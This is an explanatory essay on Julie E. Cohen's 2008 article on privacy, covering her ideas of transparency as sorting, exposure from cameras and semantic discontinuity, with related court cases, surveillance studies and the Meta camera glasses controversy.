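# Julie E. Cohen's "Privacy, Visibility, Transparency, and Exposure" (2008) and the critique of transparency

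## What does Cohen mean by "transparency", and why is surveillance more than watching?

*Privacy, Visibility, Transparency, and Exposure* (2008) is an essay on privacy law by Julie E. Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University. She contributed it to the University of Chicago Law School's Surveillance Symposium, and the *University of Chicago Law Review* published it (volume 75, pages 181–201). She argues that American lawyers think about privacy too much in terms of being seen, and so overlook two harms of surveillance. The first is that it sorts people into categories, which can happen without anyone looking at them. The second, which she calls exposure, is that it changes the spaces people live in. She discusses "transparency" mostly in her argument about sorting.

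In her 2008 essay, Cohen mostly uses "transparency" to describe people, whereas debates about regulating technology use it for something an institution owes the public. A lender explains how its credit model works, for example, or a platform publishes its rules for ranking posts. We can call this system transparency. In Cohen's sense, a borrower or user becomes transparent when a firm or agency assigns her to a category and can then infer her behaviour and preferences from it. Cohen notes that this informational transparency runs only one way, because the formulas used to sort people stay hidden.

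Informational transparency also differs from visibility, which means being open to view or, by extension, having one's information accessible to others. For example, a pharmacy receipt left on a table is visible, but the buyer becomes transparent when an insurer combines the receipt with a few hundred other records and classifies her as probably diabetic.

### How privacy came to mean not being seen

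American courts have long protected people more against visual intrusion than against the misuse of information about them. The common law recognises four privacy torts, or civil wrongs for which a victim can sue. Cohen classes two of them as mainly visual, namely intruding on someone's seclusion and using someone's name or likeness without permission. For these, a plaintiff need only show that the conduct violated generally accepted standards of behaviour. The other two, which deal with information, are much narrower. A suit over the publication of private facts requires the facts to be embarrassing, and a suit for "false light" requires falsehood. A record that is true and not embarrassing supports neither claim, even if someone has drawn a damaging conclusion from it.

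The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches by the government. Under its "reasonable expectation of privacy" test, an official has generally carried out a search if they intrude on something a person tries to keep private and society is prepared to recognise that expectation of privacy as reasonable. A search for evidence of a crime normally requires a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) applies the test to the location records that Google collected from people's phones.

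Cohen found the same preference for sight in the constitutional cases of her time. Police conducted a search if they pointed a thermal imager at a house, but not if they went through rubbish the owner had left out for collection. *Chatrie* narrows that gap, since location records are data rather than something anyone "sees". But a claim still depends on who gained access to what, and hardly at all on what they concluded from it afterwards.

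It doesn't surprise Cohen that people describe a loss of privacy as being watched. They are objecting to falling under someone else's knowledge or power, and in Western culture seeing stands for both. God is all-seeing, managers exercise "oversight", and a person who has understood something says "I see". In popular debate the watcher is Big Brother, the face of the state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Academics prefer the Panopticon, a model prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells stand in a ring around a central tower, where a guard can see into any cell without being seen. Since prisoners never know when the guard is looking, they have reason to behave all the time.

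These images make it hard to see a privacy problem in a practice that doesn't look like watching. Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, reasoned this way in December 2005, when he defended domestic data-gathering by American intelligence agencies. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005), he wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He argued that a computer is not sentient, and that because it first sifts the data for useful names and numbers, no officer reads most of it. The blog TeachPrivacy objected that on this reasoning the government could collect everything without invading anyone's privacy. Posner is right if privacy means that no human being looks, but on Cohen's account he overlooks the importance of the sifting, which divides a population into people worth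 an officer's attention and everyone else.

By 2008 a group of legal scholars had already moved some way beyond treating privacy as freedom from being watched. Neil Richards had named their work the "information privacy law project", and Cohen counts herself among them. They were answering sceptics who said that most single items of personal data are too banal to protect, and that people hand them over willingly when they buy things. Daniel Solove replied that the items end up in "digital dossiers", which threaten a range of everyday interests. Helen Nissenbaum replied with the idea of "contextual integrity". She argued that people behave differently in different settings, and that a firm upsets their expectations when it collects and combines their data across those settings. Both scholars focus on whether others can get information about a person rather than on whether they can see her.

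Cohen accepts the correction but thinks it is incomplete. People who worry about access assume that the information already exists, and much of it doesn't. Labels such as "at risk", "no-fly", "soccer moms" and "shotguns and pickups", she writes, "are not preexisting facts". A traveller has a name, an itinerary and perhaps a ticket he paid for in cash before any agency takes an interest in him, but he becomes "no-fly" only when officials draw up a list and put him on it. The people who run the system have then produced new information about him, and that information keeps him off the plane.

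This holds better for some of her examples than for others. "No-fly" is a status that exists only because officials confer it. "At risk" is an estimate, which can reflect a condition the person already has, such as a weak heart. Even then, someone had to choose which outcome to predict, which traits to count and how high a score must be before the label applies, and no one could have discovered those choices by observing the patient more closely.

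### Three accounts of how the sorting works

To explain how surveillance works, Cohen draws on three bodies of theory from surveillance studies, a field in which sociologists, geographers and others examine both the institutions that watch and the people they watch.

Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, made the Panopticon famous in *Discipline and Punish*, and American lawyers mostly took from him the image of the watchtower. Cohen points out that for Foucault the tower was a metaphor for something more comprehensive. In his account, legal systems define people by universal norms, while the disciplines of modern society "characterize, classify, specialize; they distribute along a scale, around a norm". That is, they rank people against one another and may disqualify those who rank badly. This depends more on statistics than on watching. It doesn't require a central authority,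 and it is most powerful when many ordinary institutions do it at once.

Cohen's definition of transparency comes out of this reading. Surveillance makes people's behaviour and preferences transparent "by conforming them to preexisting frameworks". This is consistent with her remark that the labels are not preexisting facts. The category "soccer mom" exists before a given woman walks into the shop, but her membership in it becomes a fact about her only when a marketer puts her in it.

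Haggerty and Ericson (2000), in *The surveillant assemblage*, argued that neither Big Brother nor the Panopticon captured how surveillance had come to work. Drawing on the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, they describe systems that began separately and have converged. Together, these systems lift a person's activities out of the places where they happened, break them into streams of data, and reassemble the streams into a "data double" that officials and firms can act on. Haggerty and Ericson compare this structure to a plant that sends up shoots from a spreading root, because its parts are only loosely connected and closing one has little effect on the rest. Cohen also adopts their point that people, unlike prison inmates, join willingly, entering customer databases in return for discounts, status and entertainment.

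Eneman, Ljungberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Ontological Shift in Surveillance* that live facial recognition by the police does more than reassemble people into data doubles, because the software estimates how probable a resemblance is and does not establish who anyone is. This extends Cohen's point even to a statement like "This is the man on our list", which sounds like a preexisting fact but depends on someone deciding that a score is high enough.

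Performance theory allows people more freedom. Its proponents hold that people make their identities by performing for different audiences, rather than having one fixed identity underneath their conduct. Someone who is stern in court and silly with her nephews isn't deceiving either audience. These theorists object to surveillance because it tries to turn a person into a fixed text that means the same to every reader, and they see the struggle for privacy as an effort to keep several identities. They also think that people are fairly good at resisting classification, and that those under surveillance know roughly what is going on and only partly comply.

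These accounts disagree about how much freedom people have left, and none of them fits easily with the liberal tradition in which American legal academics train, which assumes an autonomous individual and trusts that human nature can be known neutrally. Cohen combines them by placing actual people on a continuum between the wholly autonomous self and the wholly constructed self, two extremes she finds "equally implausible". She can then adopt Foucault's suspicion of claims to knowledge, draw on Haggerty and Ericson's account of the pleasures of being enrolled in surveillance, and use performance theory to ask how far people can still experiment.

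Cohen keeps liberalism's ideal of self-determination, which a society can hold without believing that anyone fully lives up to it. A society with that ideal has reason to worry about pervasive transparency, because it narrows the room people have to criticise, try things out and become different. In her view, consent does not automatically remove the worry, because people are giving up part of what lets them form wishes of their own. Her way of keeping the ideal is attractive, but she does more to assert than to demonstrate that transparency narrows people's room. She offers no way to tell how much room a given amount of sorting takes away.

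### A shopper and her score

Suppose a shopper applies for a store's instalment plan (the numbers here are invented). The store has records of 1,000 earlier customers with habits like hers, and 200 of them missed a payment, so its software gives her a risk of 20 per cent. That is above the store's cut-off of 15 per cent, so the store puts her in the "high risk" category and charges her double the normal interest, as it does everyone in that category. Larger instalments are harder to meet, and over the next year 250 in every 1,000 of these customers miss a payment. The store feeds the year's records back into the software, and the next shopper with the same habits gets a score of 25 per cent.

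The store may have mixed up her file with someone else's, or the earlier customers may have differed from her in some way that matters. American critics of profiling had stressed such harms of error. Jeffrey Rosen, in his book *The Unwanted Gaze*, worried about people being "judged out of context" from a few stray facts. Lageson (2025), in *The artificially unintelligent data double*, finds that data doubles have become more powerful but are still fundamentally flawed. Better data would correct such errors, but Cohen objects that anyone who criticizes profiling only for its errors assumes that a person has a fixed, true self, which a good enough profile would get right.

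Even if the 20 per cent figure was correct, and the 25 per cent figure a year later is too, the shopper is no better off. The store has still placed her on a scale and charged her for her position on it, and that charge helped cause the missed payments that now justify it.

Cohen had already described this loop in *Privacy, Ideology, and Technology* (2001), a response to Rosen's book. When firms adjust their conduct to correlations in their customer databases, she wrote, hypotheses about risk turn into "self-fulfilling prophecies", and people whom nobody will employ or insure have trouble becoming employable or insurable. She did not think Rosen's remedy, more context, would help them, because making sense of any context requires treating some facts as more important than others, so even a very detailed profile is still a classification. People also respond to what others show them and how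 others treat them, and over time this changes their habits and preferences, which is part of what Cohen later called modulation (2013).

### If the score is right, who is harmed?

Economists have a reply to this, which Cohen set out in 2001. For Posner and the economist George Stigler, privacy lets a person get a loan or a job on better terms than she would if the lender or employer knew more about her. Without that privacy, she pays what she actually costs them, which hardly seems like an injury. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner's contribution to the Chicago symposium, similarly argues that people who conceal things for practical advantage often have "disreputable" motives, like the applicant who hides a criminal record from an employer.

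A more troubling version came from the same symposium. Strahilevitz (2008), in *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination*, argued that employers who cannot look up criminal records guess from race and sex instead, so that law-abiding Black men are penalised for other people's convictions. He relied chiefly on a survey in which Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll asked employers about their most recent hire for a job that required no degree. Among employers who ran background checks, 24 per cent had hired a Black worker, against 14.8 per cent of those who ran none. The difference was larger at firms that refused to take ex-offenders, as one would expect if employers were using race as a proxy for a record. Other findings were mixed. Keith Finlay found that putting records online was associated with a fall of slightly more than 2 per cent in the employment of young Black men. Shawn Bushway,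 using essentially the same data, found that Black workers earned more in the states where records were easiest to get.

That evidence was mixed, but the argument is a real difficulty for Cohen, whose 2008 paper reports with apparent sympathy the view that transparency and discrimination are inseparable. If Holzer, Raphael and Stoll are right, a Black applicant with no convictions gains by becoming *more* transparent. Her best answer is probably that Strahilevitz compares a crude way of sorting with a finer one. An applicant with a record loses when employers switch to the finer one. In an earlier survey by the same economists, only 38 per cent of employers said they would definitely or probably hire such an applicant, and a more exact check does nothing to help him become someone they would hire.

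Cohen (2019), in *Turning Privacy Inside Out*, responds to the objection with a thought experiment. She asks why employers shouldn't use personality tests and forecasts of reoffending to decide whom to hire, given that jobs are scarce, few candidates are truly unique, and the tools are growing more precise. The common answer is that the tools are flawed and discriminatory, and Cohen thinks that answer is often enough to rule them out. But if these problems were fixed, she argues, anyone who still resisted could only be relying on beliefs about the dignity and moral worth of human beings. Her own complaint is that actuarial decision-making, which judges a person by statistical patterns, treats people as collections of data points, even when the prediction is accurate and even when it results in a cheaper loan.

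This identifies the disagreement well, though it will not persuade anyone who feels no resistance to begin with. Cohen more or less concedes this when she writes in the same article that privacy "must be chosen" and that nobody can derive it from philosophical first principles. She also goes too far in saying that dignity is the only ground left, because her 2001 argument supplies another. In the shopper's case, the forecast of 25 per cent was accurate partly because the store had acted on the forecast of 20, and 50 people in every 1,000 missed payments they would otherwise have made. Those people are economically worse off even though the data contain no mistakes.

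Accurate prediction can therefore harm people. How often it does depends on how strongly the treatment people receive affects the behaviour being predicted. That is an empirical question, and the answer will vary across credit, hiring and airport screening. Where the effect is weak, the case against an accurate score has to rest on Cohen's claims about dignity and the freedom to develop. A reader who gives those little weight can accept her whole description of surveillance without sharing her alarm. Cohen does not ask for an end to sorting. In 2001 she granted that lenders should have some information about borrowers' credit histories, and in 2008 she wrote that transparency is a question of degree and that the law neither can nor should regulate it in every instance.

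## What is exposure, and why might a camera matter when nobody is watching?

A store can sort its customers without anyone looking at them. Cohen calls the second harm exposure. She argues that a camera can change a place even if nobody sorts the people in it or looks at the pictures.

Cohen's example is a woman reading a newspaper at a café table in a plaza, in front of a downtown office building. The building's owner has installed easily visible cameras that film the plaza day and night. The cameras are old analogue machines, so the woman can reasonably assume that they feed only the building's security system and that someone soon records over the tapes. Nobody adds her to a database, and probably nobody ever looks at the footage of her.

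If privacy is only about information, the woman has little to complain about. The tapes briefly hold pictures of her reading, which any passer-by could have seen. American law reaches the same result by starting from who owns the place. It generally allows surveillance in public spaces and in spaces that the person being watched doesn't own. Courts make exceptions where an expectation of privacy is reasonable, so a tenant is protected from a landlord who spies on her in rooms he owns. But Cohen points out that even these exceptions depend on who can get information about what happens in a place, not on what it is like to be there. On the usual view, someone who walks into a plaza has implicitly agreed to be seen there, and in any case isn't injured until a human being perceives something.

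People in the woman's position often do mind, though, and Cohen thinks a theory that can't explain why is incomplete. She calls what they mind "exposure." She describes it as a "condition" because somebody has designed the space so that it leaves people open to observation and limits what they can do there. The woman in the plaza was already visible before the cameras went up, and the cameras left her exposed as well.

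### What the camera does to the plaza

Cohen's argument starts with the geographer Hille Koskela's claim that video surveillance turns space into a "container" for passive objects. A guard at a monitor sees the plaza as an area with things in it, including the woman. Koskela contrasted this with control that ranks people against a norm, which requires information about each person. Cohen thinks both forms of control are equally part of the Panopticon, because Foucault's prison controlled people through its architecture as well as through statistics.

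Cohen then describes what the woman has lost, using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's term "disability," which means the absence of a power. The woman has two disabilities. She can't avoid the gaze without leaving the plaza, and she can't find out who is behind it or where to complain. Hohfeld was writing about legal powers, such as the power to make a contract, and Cohen extends his term to practical ones. I think this is useful because it makes the loss more definite than a feeling of unease. If a stranger at the next table stares at the woman, she can stare back or ask him what he wants, but neither response works on a camera.

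Someone who has lost these powers comes to expect surveillance and puts up with it. A lawyer would say she now has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the plaza, and so no grounds for complaint. Cohen argues that the expectation of being watched and the passivity it produces "are precisely the problem".

A camera also changes how a place feels. Koskela observed that it can stand for both safety and danger. A woman crossing the plaza at night may be glad of the camera and also take it as a sign that people get attacked there. American scholars mostly talked about a "chilling effect", meaning that people hold back from lawful activities because they fear the consequences, but this concept misses changes in mood. Cohen describes those changes using the anthropologist Marc Augé's distinction between places, which have a history and relationships, and "non-places", where people are solitary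 and passing through. Augé's critics objected that the same location can be a place for one person and a non-place for another. An airport is a place to the people who work there, and a wealthy residential street may be a non-place to someone whom the residents suspect on sight. Cohen accepts this, treats the distinction as a matter of degree, and argues that surveillance makes places more like non-places.

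Cohen argues that surveillance aimed at transparency channels difference, while exposure keeps unplanned difference from emerging. A marketer doesn't mind that a "soccer mom" differs from her neighbours, because he can label the difference and sell to it. But if the cameras in the plaza lead two strangers who might have danced there not to, there is no difference to label. This claim about exposure is the most original in the essay and also the hardest to check, because the loss consists of things that never happened.

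### Do people behave differently under cameras?

In *Big brother*, Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024) tested a related idea in a laboratory. They left students alone in a booth. One group had cameras pointed at them and had seen the live feed in the next room; for the other group, the researchers removed the cameras. Each student was shown a flickering pattern in one eye and a face in the other. The flicker hid the face for a few seconds, and the student pressed a key as soon as any part of the face became visible. Among the 46 students in the main comparison, those on camera took 3.02 seconds on average to press the key, and the others took 3.79.

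Fear of disclosure can hardly explain this, since finding a face on a screen reveals nothing anyone would want to hide. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 42 new students and striped patterns instead of faces, the cameras made no significant difference (3.81 seconds against 3.86). In the main experiment, the students under the cameras were no more anxious after the task than before it, and they reported no more self-awareness than the others. Most felt only mildly watched, and all believed that being watched hadn't affected their performance. So the cameras seem to have changed how the students perceived other people without frightening them, which fits Cohen's view that the effect on experience goes beyond a chilling effect. But the study is small, and noticing a face sooner is very different from becoming passive in a plaza. The students also believed that someone was watching,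 so the experiment can't show how an unwatched camera affects people.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Dear, Dutton and Fox, which Seymour and colleagues cite, offers better evidence on that point. Cameras reduced antisocial behaviour by 16 per cent, and images of watching eyes reduced it by 35 per cent. A picture of eyes records nothing, so people evidently respond to the appearance of observation even when nobody is collecting information. This only partly supports Cohen's argument. If a picture has a larger effect than a camera, the cause may be a simple sense of company rather than the shift in power she describes. The decline was also in antisocial behaviour, which most of us would like to see less of.

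### The same woman, online

Cohen next has the woman open a laptop, browse the web, write blog posts under a pseudonym and send email. The legal answer hardly changes, because other people own the networks and people increasingly know that firms and governments may be monitoring them. Some privacy scholars had concluded that spatial language was useless for online conduct, which has no fixed location. Cohen replies that the woman is always in one social space, made up of the plaza and the networks layered over it, which she calls networked space. What the woman does in the plaza can have consequences online and vice versa, and the networks keep traces of what she read and whom she wrote to.

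If privacy in networked space can't depend on an address, it needs another basis. Cohen finds one in the law's special treatment of the home, which she reads as shorthand for a broader interest in avoiding exposure. At home people can wander from room to room, read whatever interests them, say what they think and be intimate with each other. She wants the law to recognise some of that freedom elsewhere, as a zone where people can move and think without constant observation.

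A natural experiment bears on whether online surveillance shrinks that zone. In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American online surveillance, including a programme called PRISM. Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), compared traffic to Wikipedia articles before and after the revelations. The Washington Times (2016) reported that he used 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", and that views fell by nearly 30 per cent. He also fitted separate trend lines to the periods before and after, and measured the gap between them at the time of the revelations. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) explains this method, which gave an immediate drop of over 30 per cent.

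The revelations changed what readers believed about the space they were in, though the articles were the same and reading them was still lawful. Cohen would expect readers to behave differently as a result, but the older explanation fits equally well. Someone who avoids the article on jihad may be afraid of ending up on a list, which is a fear about information. Traffic figures can't distinguish that fear from the effect of exposure, so Penney's study is good evidence that surveillance deters reading but weak evidence that exposure is a distinct harm.

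### The man at the next table

So far the watchers have been institutions. Cohen now supposes that the woman throws her paper cup into the bushes, and another customer photographs her with his phone and posts the picture to a site that shames people for such things. Steve Mann, an activist who opposes surveillance, called this "coveillance". He thought it avoided surveillance's political problems because the watchers are equals. Privacy sceptics concluded instead that once everyone carries a camera, nobody can expect privacy from anyone.

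Cohen answers the sceptics that if coveillance differs from surveillance, it can't excuse surveillance, and if they are the same, people have an interest in avoiding both. She also doubts that the watchers are always equals. If the man had posted the picture to a site that collects photographs of "hot chicks", many women would have taken it as an act of subordination. The picture also doesn't stay among equals, since employers search for applicants online and public authorities have asked people to name those photographed at a protest rally.

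CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses raises privacy and consent* (2026) reported that a man secretly filmed a woman named Toluwa with a camera built into his glasses. In CNN's account, carried by ABC17 News, he sent her the footage, saying he wanted to "run it past" her, and then posted it although she hadn't explicitly agreed. She thinks it got more than 200,000 views. Other women have been filmed at work, at the gym and on the beach, according to a University of Sydney (2026) study of videos linked to "pick-up artist" communities. Hong (2026), in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*, reports that the researchers analysed over 350 videos and classed the behaviour in 60 per cent of them as potentially harassing. The harassment tended to be worse when the recording seemed more covert.

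The camera in Cohen's plaza is visible but the watcher is hidden, while the glasses hide the camera and leave the watcher in view. Either way, the woman can't tell whether anyone is recording her. The effect also reaches people who aren't in the videos. Once it is common knowledge that ordinary-looking glasses may contain a camera, anyone sitting opposite a pair has reason to wonder whether they are being recorded, even if the wearer is only reading the menu. This is exposure in Cohen's sense, though the glasses are still uncommon enough that few cafés can have changed much yet.

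Meta's answer is a light on the frame that signals recording. CBS News' *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others* (2026) reported that the company now disables the camera if someone tampers with the light or covers it partway through a recording. The light restores one of the lost powers, because a woman who notices it knows who is filming and can object. But a lawyer, Gene Kang, told Hong that a person who sees a phone pointed at her and does nothing may have given implied consent. By that reasoning, a more obvious light would weaken her claim if she stayed silent.

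The legal fight over the glasses is largely about information. On 31 August 2026, plaintiffs suing Meta in California widened their complaint to cover people who never wore the glasses but appeared in recordings. According to Fortune (2026), the suit concerns what Meta did with the footage, which allegedly went to contractors for labelling and then into AI training data. Face recognition would combine Cohen's two harms, since a stranger could look at the woman in the café and learn who she is. In June 2026, WIRED found substantial parts of such a system, called NameTag, in Meta's app. Meta, which had never enabled the system publicly, removed the code a day after the report.

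If the woman posts her own whereabouts because she wants people to know, Cohen thinks it is too simple to say either that she has waived her privacy or that she has taken charge of her image. Friendships and communities depend on showing different things to different people, and some people use self-exposure to resist what others say about them. But Cohen calls their control over the terms of their exposure "largely illusory". She cites Jane Bailey and Ian Kerr, who showed that strangers turn images meant to assert women's ownership of their bodies into pornography, and that employers and police read what people wrote for their friends. The wish to be seen may also come partly from surveillance, which leads audiences to prize whatever looks caught on camera.

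### Why not hide?

In 2008 privacy activists were wrapping their passports in foil to stop strangers from scanning the radio chips inside, but travellers still had to take the passports out at the border. Cohen thinks most hiding tools fail in this way, because people need transactions that require them to identify themselves, and these are becoming more common. Someone who wears a mask in public also looks suspicious, partly because everyone else relies on the ordinary anonymity of a crowd. If that anonymity disappeared and people had to choose between hiding and being identified, the character of public life would change whichever they chose. Filming the watchers, which Mann called sousveillance, also leaves the cameras in place.

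The current equivalent of the foil wrapper is Nearby Glasses, a free app that warns its user when Meta's glasses are close. Hong reports that it has more than 100,000 downloads and that its maker, Yves Jeanrenaud, says it is "an imperfect approach" and probably always will be. The app can prompt one person to leave the café, but it does nothing for the customers who stay. Cohen argues more generally that self-defence works one person at a time, while surveillance shapes the space everyone shares, so the response has to be collective. She doesn't say what that response would be.

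### "But she is in public"

Heidi Reamer Anderson, in *The Mythical Right to Obscurity* (2012), defends the rule that there is no privacy in public. She uses "exposure" differently from Cohen, to mean lawfully gathering true information about a person in public and passing it on without consent. Her leading example is a 2010 jaywalking stop in which a Seattle police officer punched a teenage girl in the face. A bystander's video drew over 1.7 million views, and the city's police reviewed their arrest tactics. Thirty years earlier, hardly anyone would have heard of the incident. Anderson argues that privacy scholars overstate the harm in such publicity and understate the good.

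Cohen had already granted part of this. Being in public involves some exposure, and if the prospect of it stops people from littering or driving aggressively, "so much the better". But she denies that people who accept being seen by those around them have also accepted a plaza rebuilt so that unseen people can watch it whenever they like. I find this persuasive about the owner's cameras, but it helps less with the man at the next table, who was there and could easily see the woman. Cohen's concern with power suggests why filming the officer differs from filming the woman, but she offers no rule that would permit one and forbid the other.

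The more damaging objection is that the interest is too vague for a court to use. Cohen concedes that "we lack a vocabulary" for it. She replies that the effects are real to the people who feel them, and that governments install cameras in public partly to produce them. She adds that judges still speak of "zones" and "spheres" of privacy even in cases that don't involve physical space. These replies suggest that the interest exists, but they don't tell a judge when a plaza has become too exposed. As with transparency, Cohen asks the law only to recognise exposure as an independent harm so that a discussion of remedies can begin, not to regulate every instance of it. City councils might find the idea easier to use than judges would. A council could require every camera to carry its operator's name and a number for complaints, which would remove one of the woman's two disabilities without requiring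 anyone to measure her unease.

### What the courts have protected since

American constitutional law has moved considerably since 2008, mostly in another direction. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone connected to. This was a departure because the records covered movements in public and a phone company already held them. *Chatrie* went further. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. Google produced data on 19 users, the police narrowed these to nine, and Google named three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The Supreme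 Court disagreed on 29 June 2026 and left the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court below, to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Some of the reasoning sounds like Cohen's. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, said that the small amount of data didn't matter much because the government could choose which two hours to take from a record of all a user's movements. She called this "a virtual panopticon". The Court is therefore worried about the government's standing ability to look, as well as what an officer happened to see. It also rejects the idea that people lose their expectations of privacy merely because technology has advanced beyond them, which answers part of Cohen's complaint about the test.

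Even so, the protection is against the accumulation of data and police access to it. According to the Court, the search took place when the police acquired the records, so the ruling doesn't stop a company from compiling them. Kagan also distinguished an older case about tracking a car on public roads, where the driver was in plain view. The woman in the plaza is in plain view too. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't apply to the building's owner or a man wearing camera glasses.

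Google made the change closest to what Cohen had in mind. In July 2025, almost a year before the ruling, it began storing Location History on users' own devices instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The redesign removed the standing capacity, at least for one company's records and for as long as Google keeps the design.

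## What is semantic discontinuity, and why would gaps in systems protect people?

"Semantic discontinuity" is Cohen's name for the gaps and mismatches between legal, technical and commercial systems that stop information from flowing smoothly among them. The phrase doesn't appear in her 2008 essay; she introduced it in *Configuring the Networked Self* (2012, mainly pp. 239–41 and 248–66) and restated it in *What Privacy Is For* (2013). In 2008 she called for a collective response to surveillance but didn't describe one, and semantic discontinuity is her proposal. She argues that law should preserve and widen some of these gaps so that people have room to move even if they do nothing to hide.

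The 2012 book covers copyright and computer security as well as privacy. In it, Cohen argues that the rules restrict cultural and technical information too tightly but often let personal information flow anywhere.

### How a gap protects someone

Cohen defines semantic discontinuity as "the opposite of seamlessness". It arises because the rules and technical standards for collecting, storing and exchanging information are complicated and fit together badly.

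Suppose a warehouse worker sees a doctor about depression and posts about it in an online support group. The clinic files him under a patient number, his employer under a payroll number and the forum under a nickname. Confidentiality rules forbid the clinic to tell his employer, and the employer's software couldn't read the clinic's diagnostic codes anyway. Nobody on the forum knows his real name. No one designed these obstacles to work together, but because of them his manager will probably learn about the depression only if he tells her.

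Deciding whether to tell her is part of what Cohen calls boundary management, the everyday work of adjusting what one reveals, to whom and in what setting. In 2013 Cohen described privacy as breathing room for this work. People assume, for instance, that confiding in the passenger in the next seat isn't the same as confiding in their employer. She thinks more than embarrassment is at stake, because people are still developing when they enter these settings, and they depend on chance encounters as well as on plans. The worker may call himself ill on the forum long before he would say it at work, or decide that the word doesn't fit. If all three organisations shared one file, each would have a record of his first attempt to describe himself.

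Cohen doesn't think gaps free anyone from social influence. She wants to keep personal development and communal values from moving "in lockstep".

### What the gaps are meant to resist

Modulation is Cohen's 2013 term for surveillance that adjusts continuously to what a person does. A firm collects data on a woman's behaviour, uses it to choose the search results, advertisements and prices she sees next, records how she reacts, and adjusts again. She can influence the process by clicking or changing a setting, but the firm decides how to respond. The store that offered an instalment plan scored its shopper once, when she applied, but a modulating store would revise its offers every time she opened its app. Each offer would appeal to her existing tastes while steering them towards whatever earned the store more.

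Most people don't experience modulation as oppression, and Cohen thinks it is powerful because it is so ordinary. She also fears its effect on politics, because citizens need some discomfort to demand improvements and modulation keeps adjusting what they see to their comfort level. She supports this prediction about people's character more with theory than with measurement.

Cohen's narrower claim that better privacy settings can't stop modulation is easier to accept. Users who correct their advertising preferences make the next round of targeting more accurate. Modulation needs a steady supply of data that fits together, and gaps interrupt that supply.

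### Two ways to run a benefits office

Cohen's most concrete example in 2013 came from public benefits. She warned against setting disability payments by each person's precise level of need, and against real-time monitoring of food purchases to supervise the diets of people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. She raised these cases while discussing due process, the right to fair procedure, and then turned to semantic discontinuity as a related strategy. She didn't describe an alternative, so the coarse system here is invented, as are the people and all the numbers.

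Ray and Ines both have multiple sclerosis. An office that uses coarse categories gives claimants a medical examination every two years and then puts them in bands that pay $400, $700 or $1,000 a month. Ray and Ines are both in the middle band. Ray's actual extra costs are $620 a month and Ines's are $790, so he gets $80 too much and she gets $90 too little. The office knows little about them beyond their bands and examination results.

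A fine-grained office links Ray's and Ines's medical records to their phones and recalculates their payments every month. It pays Ray $620 and Ines $790. If Ines gets worse in March, it can raise her payment in April, whereas the coarse office might leave her short for another year. But it can do this only by watching them. If Ray dances at his sister's wedding and his phone records 9,000 steps, the office may cut his next payment, so he has a reason to sit out the dancing or leave his phone in a drawer. If the office also links his health file to supermarket tills, officials can see that a man whose doctor told him to lose weight has bought a large cake, but not that the cake is for a party.

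The coarse office also loses money to fraud. Say 20 in every 1,000 people in the middle band secretly hold full-time jobs that disqualify them. If the medical examinations catch 8 of them and a comparison with payroll records would catch 18, skipping the comparison costs 10 × $700 × 12, or $84,000 a year. The office could recover that money without linking everything if, once a year, it asked the tax authority whether each claimant has a full-time wage and received only a yes or a no. So a supporter of semantic discontinuity can accept some links, provided that someone has asked what information each one needs to carry.

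Cohen's preference for coarse categories is consistent with her 2008 complaint that surveillance sorts people. An official learns little about any one person from a band that holds hundreds of very different people, so the band makes them less transparent in her sense. In 2019 Cohen added an argument from the rule of law, which requires officials to treat like cases alike under general rules. With enough data, no two cases are alike, and the requirement means little. She granted that the case for personalisation is strong in medical treatment, and suggested only that the calculation "might be different" for credit or disability benefits.

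Her caution is justified, because the bands treat Ray and Ines the same even though they differ, and Ines loses $90 a month for privacy she may not want. An office could make its bands generous enough that most errors favoured the claimant, but taxpayers would pay for that.

The same trade-off changed Frank Pasquale's mind about a plan he had supported. The copyright scholar Terry Fisher had proposed a light tax on communication networks that would pay artists according to how often people played or watched their work. In his review of *Configuring the Networked Self*, Pasquale (2014) objected that artists would inflate their counts, so some authority would have to monitor who was watching what, just to set the right ratio between Lady Gaga's income and Lana Del Rey's. He suggested minimum and maximum payments instead. He also doubted that exact counts measure the right thing, since someone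 might reasonably value one hearing of a great song above a hundred plays of background music.

### Room for manoeuvre

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, took Cohen to mean that freedom sometimes depends on imperfect control. As governments and firms build more systems to enforce their rules, the gaps in those systems, some deliberate and some accidental, leave people room to manoeuvre and improvise, though they also let some violations go unpunished. Balkin compared this to the American rule against prior restraints, under which courts may punish unlawful speech after publication but rarely let the government stop it beforehand. He thought semantic discontinuity was only part of an account of freedom, which would also need access to knowledge and effective transparency. Cohen's book does treat both as separate conditions for human flourishing.

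Michael Madison had noticed something similar in copyright in 2000. Older copyright law operated in a world with physical breaks. An original differed from a copy, and a reader who owned a book could use it in ways its author could not prevent. Digital distribution was closing these breaks, because a publisher could make readers click through a licence and have software enforce it without anyone interpreting the law. The parallel supports Cohen's argument because it suggests that gaps were useful even where nobody was thinking about privacy.

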